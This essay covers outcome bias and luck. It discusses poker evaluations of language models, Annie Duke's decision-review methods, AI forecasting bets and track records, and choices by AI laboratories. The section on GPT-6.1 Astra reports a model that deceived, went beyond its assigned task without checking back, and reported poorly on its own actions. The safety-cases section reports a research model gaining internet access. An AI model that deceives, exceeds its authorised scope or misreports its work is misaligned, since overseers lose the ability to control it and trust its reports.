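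The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of hands. Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, so over 100 hands the standard error is 13/√100 = 1.3 big blinds per hand for each model, and about 1.8 for the difference between two models. The gap between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 is 3.1 big blinds per hand, or 1.7 standard errors. Two equally good players would finish at least that far apart about 9% of the time. Nine models make 36 pairs, so about three pairs should show such a gap even if all nine models were equally good. GPT-5-mini's winnings of 236 big blinds per 100 hands are also implausible, since a strong professional wins about 5.

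An edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands is 0.05 per hand. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, a player needs (2 × 13/0.05)² hands, or about 270,000, for that edge to equal two standard errors. With the standard deviation that AIVAT achieved, about 26,000 would be enough. At either sample size, a player with exactly this edge would measure above two standard errors only half the time, and raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many hands.

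The figure of 5 for professionals comes from Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. They had each language model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program stronger than Slumbot, and scored the models with AIVAT. For the four best models, the chip results differed greatly from the luck-adjusted scores.

| Model | Chips won per 100 hands (big blinds) | Luck-adjusted |
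|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |

On chips alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to beat one of the best poker programs in the world, and GPT-5.4 appeared to be far better than GPT-5.3. After the adjustment, all four lost heavily. Their adjusted scores had standard errors between 3 and 4.4, so their order means little. The same calculation as before gives a standard error of about 18 for the unadjusted scores. The true figure was probably higher, because these players started each hand with twice as many big blinds as those in the AIVAT experiment.

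Luck-adjusted scores are precise enough to detect improvements of a few big blinds per 100 hands. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 expert players' written advice, selected to suit each situation. Its losses to the same program fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Detecting that difference at two standard errors from raw chip results would take roughly 240,000 hands with the advice and another 240,000 without it.

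Even with luck removed, the score is not a complete measure of skill. Provost and colleagues point out that their program plays close to an equilibrium strategy and doesn't adapt to its opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock will break even against an opponent who chooses at random, but lose every round to one who notices the pattern. The language models' play was predictable in a similar way, and a more observant opponent would probably do better against them than the program does.

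Duplicate poker is a simpler approach that needs no value estimates. Two players go through a set of deals, then swap seats and play the same cards again. If aces lose to kings, each player suffers that bad beat once and the two results cancel. Some luck remains, since the players may bet differently the second time. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this format for a tournament of ten language models, with 20,000 hands for each pair and 180,000 for each model. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 47 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, losing 95 (95% confidence interval −103 to −87). This makes GPT-5 mini's large win over Slumbot look even more like a run of good cards. The tournament wasn't a direct rerun of the 100-hand comparison, though, since the opponents were other language models and the original GPT-5 didn't take part.

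### Reviewing decisions without odds

A manager who has just lost a negotiation can't replay it with the sides swapped. Annie Duke proposed several substitutes on the podcast Brain Hacks 4 Leadership (2018), all meant to keep the result from affecting the review of the decision.

Annie Duke's main rule is to describe a problem only up to the point of choice. Someone asking colleagues about a negotiation should describe what they knew about the other side, what they wanted and what the other side had just proposed, then ask what to do next. They should withhold both their own choice and the result. According to a transcript on Duke's website, people who know what their leader chose will try to make that choice make sense. She told Nautilus that great poker players ask about hands this way.

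If the colleagues don't know how the decision turned out, the leader can split them into two groups, tell one that it went well and the other that it went badly, and have them compare their analyses. This is a small version of Baron and Hershey's experiment, run on a real decision. The difference between the groups shows how much the supposed outcome affected their analyses, but not which group is nearer the truth. If everyone already knows the outcome, Duke suggests imagining the opposite one and asking what would have explained it.

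Her last method is to write down the odds and the reasons beforehand. When she advised After-School All-Stars, a charity that had been prioritizing applications for the largest grants, she had the staff estimate their chance of winning each grant and multiply it by the award. A $50,000 grant with an 80% chance is worth $40,000 on average, twice as much as a $100,000 grant with a 20% chance. The staff protested that they couldn't know the percentages, and she replied that a rough guess was better than treating every grant as certain. When they lost a grant with a 20% chance, they had already agreed that they would lose such grants four times in five. She also told them to ask foundations for their reasons after successes as well as refusals.

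These methods have much weaker support than AIVAT, which its inventors backed with a proof and simulations. Duke argues for hers from experience and thought experiments, and admits that she is still "bad at" applying them to herself. The experiments on outcome bias indirectly support hiding the result, since people who believed that results shouldn't count were still swayed by them. But those experiments don't show that a company using Duke's methods makes better decisions.

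### Playing safe, and hiding behind process

Duke thinks that judging people by results also changes what they choose. In the podcast discussion *Innovating in Bets* (Duke, Andreessen and Chokshi, 2019), she imagines Pete Carroll giving the ball to Marshawn Lynch twice and losing the Super Bowl anyway. She predicts that the headlines would have praised New England's defence, because everyone had expected those calls. A coach who fears for his job therefore has a reason to prefer the conventional play even when another is better. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen agrees that investors forgive a failure everyone else shared, and calls an unconventional failure "radioactively bad".

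The incentive is plausible, but the headlines are imaginary. Duke's evidence is that football coaches have been slow to take the fourth-down risks that statistical analysis recommends. Fear of blame would explain that, but so would distrust of the statistics. The basketball coaches who changed their line-ups after one-point losses suggest that the pressure can also encourage change rather than caution. If they were trying to satisfy an owner, being judged on results pushed them into needless changes.

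Andreessen also objects that "we don't get paid in process, we get paid in outcomes". If a bad result never counts against a decision, anyone can explain away a string of failures by saying the process was good. Duke's reply is to hold people to their earlier forecasts and to examine surprising gains as closely as losses. For example, a property investor should call the same meeting when a model's estimate is 10% too low as when it is 10% too high.

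When people record their odds in advance, they can check later whether bad luck plausibly explains their failures. Suppose a charity estimates that each of ten applications has a 20% chance of success, and none succeeds. That would happen about 11% of the time if the estimates were right, so the staff can reasonably blame luck. Now suppose it estimates an 80% chance for each of ten applications, and only three succeed. If the estimates were right, a result that bad would happen less than one time in a thousand. It is more likely that the estimates were wrong, however carefully the staff prepared them. The same record would also expose staff who always quote low odds to protect themselves, because they would win more often than they predicted.

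The calculation assumes that the applications succeed or fail independently. If one recession led every foundation to cut its giving, ten refusals would be closer to one piece of bad luck than to ten. The calculation also needs a series of similar decisions. When someone makes a choice only once in a career, a reviewer has little evidence except the reasons written down at the time.

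## Judging AI forecasts and the bets of AI laboratories

Predictions about AI often concern events that can happen only once, so nobody can repeat them and count the outcomes. If a forecaster gives an event an 8% chance and it happens, the estimate may have been too low, or it may have been sound and an unlikely event occurred.

### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, looked in 2021 for a question on which their predictions would differ. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

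In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI gave its model the contestants' two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. A comment under Christiano's post says that a prediction market on the question resolved as "yes" and that Christiano confirmed this. The wording of the bet mattered, because these unreleased models would have failed an existing challenge with the same goal, which required developers to publish their AI before the contest. Yudkowsky had noticed that condition in 2021 and staked his 16% only on the capability existing.

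The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| | Gold (what happened) | No gold |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.92² = 0.85 | 0.08² = 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.84² = 0.71 | 0.16² = 0.026 |

Over many questions, forecasters get their best average score by stating the probabilities they believe. On a single question, the best score goes to whoever gave the outcome the highest probability, however poor their reasons. Yudkowsky's score is better than Christiano's but still bad, because he also thought gold unlikely. One early trader on the prediction market pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, and even a forecast of 40% would have scored 0.36.

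Christiano used the likelihood ratio instead, and said beforehand how much each result should count. Gold was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's figure of 16% as on his own 8%, which he called one bit of credit. Four years without gold would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. He first wrote that, if Yudkowsky won, someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought 1.05 times was more accurate. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote, because neither man had thought about the Olympiad for more than a few hours and the bet was an imperfect test of their wider theories. The bet was also a weak test of the two numbers. If 16% was the right figure for questions of this kind, it would take about 87 independent questions, on average, for the results to favour 16% over 8% by 20 to 1.

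The choice of problems was also a matter of luck. Christiano had pointed out that a machine would get four attempts and that one of the contests might happen to suit it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that something like this happened, since the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the set had included one more hard problem, the same models would probably have missed gold and Yudkowsky would have lost, even though the forecasts were the same. Beforehand, Christiano expected a gold to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, but said he would change his mind less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems.

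### Many misses in the same direction

A longer list of forecasts should be a better test. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. He found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

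| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |

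Todd's worst miss was probably the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a famous unsolved problem, on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054.

Bad luck seems unlikely to explain so many errors in one direction. If each of a forecaster's central estimates had an even chance of being too low, the chance that ten independent estimates would all be too low is 1 in 1,024. A forecaster who always guesses too low would produce that result every time, so ten such misses would favour this bias over bad luck by 1,024 to 1.

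But these questions are not independent. Faster AI progress raises mathematics and programming scores together, and revenue tends to follow. If a single trend determined all ten answers, a fair forecaster would miss low on every one of them half the time, and the ten misses would favour bias by only 2 to 1, no more than the Olympiad bet favoured Yudkowsky. The real questions fall between these two cases. For measuring a forecaster's average error, *n* questions whose errors have pairwise correlation *r* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth about 1.8. Adding more forecasters helps little, because they were all watching the same trend.

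Todd's account of his errors is more useful than the count. He writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier rate, and he often forecast something halfway between. That was a reasonable central guess, but someone who takes both trends seriously should also give a range wide enough to cover them. Two of his five formal forecasts were far too low, with results outside his range. If these were 80% ranges on independent questions, at least two of the five results would fall outside them about a quarter of the time.

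He also failed to appreciate that, on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. This error had nothing to do with luck, because he could have found it in 2025 without knowing how anything turned out.

The choice of forecasts can reverse the verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only the Olympiad gold had come true. The four failures included the predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so they are more likely to prove too fast. Todd's list consists largely of numerical estimates. Even there the errors didn't all run in the same direction, since he thinks his median of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026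 may prove too high. A fair test would fix the list of forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, just as evaluators of poker programs should fix their value estimates before looking at the hands.

### Forecasts and smoothed estimates

The faster trend was easy to see on a chart by late 2026, but that doesn't mean forecasters should have seen it in early 2025. Mark Otto's column in Amstat News describes the statistical version of this hindsight error. A forecast for a given month uses only earlier data, while a smoothed estimate for that month, calculated years later, also uses the data that came afterwards. When a series jumps to a new level, the forecasts lag behind for a few periods, while the smoothed line moves through the jump as if someone had expected it. Otto compares judging a forecast against that line to judging a poker player from the couch, with every card visible.

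Otto doesn't discuss AI forecasts, but the comparison fits them. Suppose a quantity has stayed at 10 for years, then jumps to 20 and stays there. A forecaster who moves halfway towards each new observation will predict 10, then 15, then 17.5. Every forecast is too low, but the rule may be a good one if most past jumps turned out to be noise. The errors halve each time, however, and a forecaster whose errors stayed the same size would not be learning from the data. Todd reports that he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

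### Coming first and being better

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (October 2026). But when Metaculus compared teams on questions from roughly the same period, ten professional forecasters finished slightly ahead of the ten best bots, by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 93% of the time, so this is a statistical tie.

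The two results are compatible. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in July, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), that the Cup has only about fifty questions a season and involves a good deal of luck, and that people had taken the top two places in the spring. On 20 August, with the summer contest still running, bots held five of the top ten places and a person was second, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). If those ten contestants were equally good, bots would take both top places (5/10) × (4/9) of the time, or 22%, so the win is weak evidence that the best bots are better than the best people.

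The evidence that bots have improved is much stronger. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.4 to 28.6. By spring 2026, *FutureEval Spring Results* put their lead at 1.25 points, with an interval from 4.9 in the professionals' favour to 2.4 in the bots'. Luck can't plausibly explain that change, but the drop to 0.26 in the summer could easily be chance.

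A tie doesn't prove that AI and human forecasters are equal, and people still disagree about whether they are. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew the conclusion in its title from a separate set of questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company whose business is human superforecasting, replied that the benchmark was flawed and that AI had not matched the company's forecasters in client work, though it conceded that this was a small sample. It also cited the large leads that Metaculus's professional forecasters had held over AI, but those leads had almost vanished by 2026.

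One extreme result can be strong evidence of skill, depending on how the trader was chosen. Alexander met the founder of a forecasting start-up who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. Someone betting at fair odds has at most a 35 in 2,000,000 chance of doing that, or about 1 in 57,000. The result would be overwhelming evidence of skill if the trader had been chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence if he was noticed because he won, since thousands of others may have tried and lost.

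### GPT-2 and the harm that did not come

The choices AI laboratories make are harder to judge than forecasts, which include a number that someone can score. Nobody knows the odds of those choices, and the result sometimes stays hidden. The experiments on outcome bias dealt with surgery, gambling and sport, so applying them to laboratories is an extrapolation, though there is no apparent reason to expect people to judge AI more fairly.

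In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company feared people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it published only a small version. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Many people have since treated the episode as a false alarm.

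The absence of harm, particularly after November, when anyone could download the full model, suggests that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI feared. It is much weaker evidence about whether the decision was sound. Suppose OpenAI had good reason to see a 10% chance that immediate release would lead to serious misuse. Nine times in ten nothing would have gone wrong, so the absence of misuse favours "harmless" over "10% risk" by only 1.11 to 1. Waiting was also more attractive while OpenAI was unsure, because it could never recall the model once it was published.

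Better criticisms of the decision were available in February 2019. Researchers complained that they couldn't check OpenAI's results without the model, and that talk of danger generated publicity. Others could have built a similar model, which would have limited the benefit of delaying the release. These objections would be just as strong if someone had later misused GPT-2.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the model nobody will see

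On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI gave up a model that was expected to be a major improvement, above all in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

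No later event can directly confirm or refute OpenAI's choice to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A poker player who folds can sometimes see the next card and learn whether the hand would have won, but OpenAI will never learn what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done with millions of users. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, "AI #195", November 2026), but that model's record, good or bad, would be little evidence of how its predecessor would have done.

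This creates a lopsided record. Someone who judges a laboratory only by visible results will notice when its standards are too lax, because released models will sooner or later cause trouble, but will miss standards that are too strict, because the loss is useful work that withheld models never did. Commercial pressure pushes toward release, since the revenue lost by withholding a model is obvious inside the company. OpenAI can partly correct for the lopsided record by checking whether scores on the two evaluations predicted how its released models behaved. If they did, that would support using the same evaluations to hold a model back.

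### AI spending after the fall in share prices

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web ("AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...", November 2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres ("Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year", November 2026).

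A fall in share prices makes earlier spending look reckless, just as the October record had made it look wise. Share prices are informative because they reflect what investors expect companies to earn, but those expectations are forecasts, and most of the data centres have years of earning ahead of them. Companies that committed money in 2025 couldn't have known the election result, although they could have allowed for the possibility.

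A hypothetical company can build a data centre for $10 billion and estimates a 60% chance of earning $20 billion from it and a 40% chance of earning $4 billion. The project is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 4 − 10 = +$3.6 billion on average, so the company should build if it can bear the risk. After it has spent $5 billion, bad news cuts the chance of the higher earnings to 30%. Expected earnings fall to 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 4 = $8.8 billion, so starting the same project now would lose $1.2 billion on average. The decision to start was still right if 60% was a fair estimate at the time. Finishing is also right if the $5 billion already spent can't be recovered, because spending the remaining $5 billion brings expected earnings of $8.8 billion.

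Most of the disagreement is about whether the equivalent of that 60% was ever fair, and a few weeks of share prices can't settle it. Todd's figures point the other way, since AI revenue by July had already passed what superforecasters expected for the end of the year. But fast revenue growth doesn't prove that the spending was wise, because costs may have grown faster. Critics have a stronger case if they point to risks that companies could see when they committed the money, such as heavy borrowing against uncertain returns.

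### Safety cases

In all three examples, outsiders have to reconstruct what the company believed when it made its decision. A safety case would give them a record of those beliefs. On the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally become safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. It calls this an aspiration and admits that AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use,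 and again before public release.

OpenAI presents safety cases as a way to manage risk, but they could also reduce outcome bias. The same November document describes a research model that gained limited internet access in September, after which OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Someone judging by harm alone might treat this as a near miss and feel reassured. If engineers had written beforehand that the model could not reach the internet, the access would prove them wrong whether or not it caused any damage. A written case also protects a careful team from hindsight bias, because reviewers can see which dangers the team considered and what evidence it had.

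A company can still use such a document to deflect criticism of its decision by pointing to the process it followed. The company usually wants to go ahead, and a long argument may contain no claim that any event could contradict. Stated probabilities would help, but for rare disasters they take a very long time to check. Suppose a laboratory puts the risk of a serious incident at 1% for each of 20 releases, and the true figure is 5%. It would still have a 36% chance of completing all 20 without an incident, compared with 82% if its estimate were right. Twenty releases without an incident would therefore favour the lower figure by only 2.3 to 1. Reviewers could learn faster from predictions about common events, such as how often a model will exceed its instructions in the first month of use by staff.
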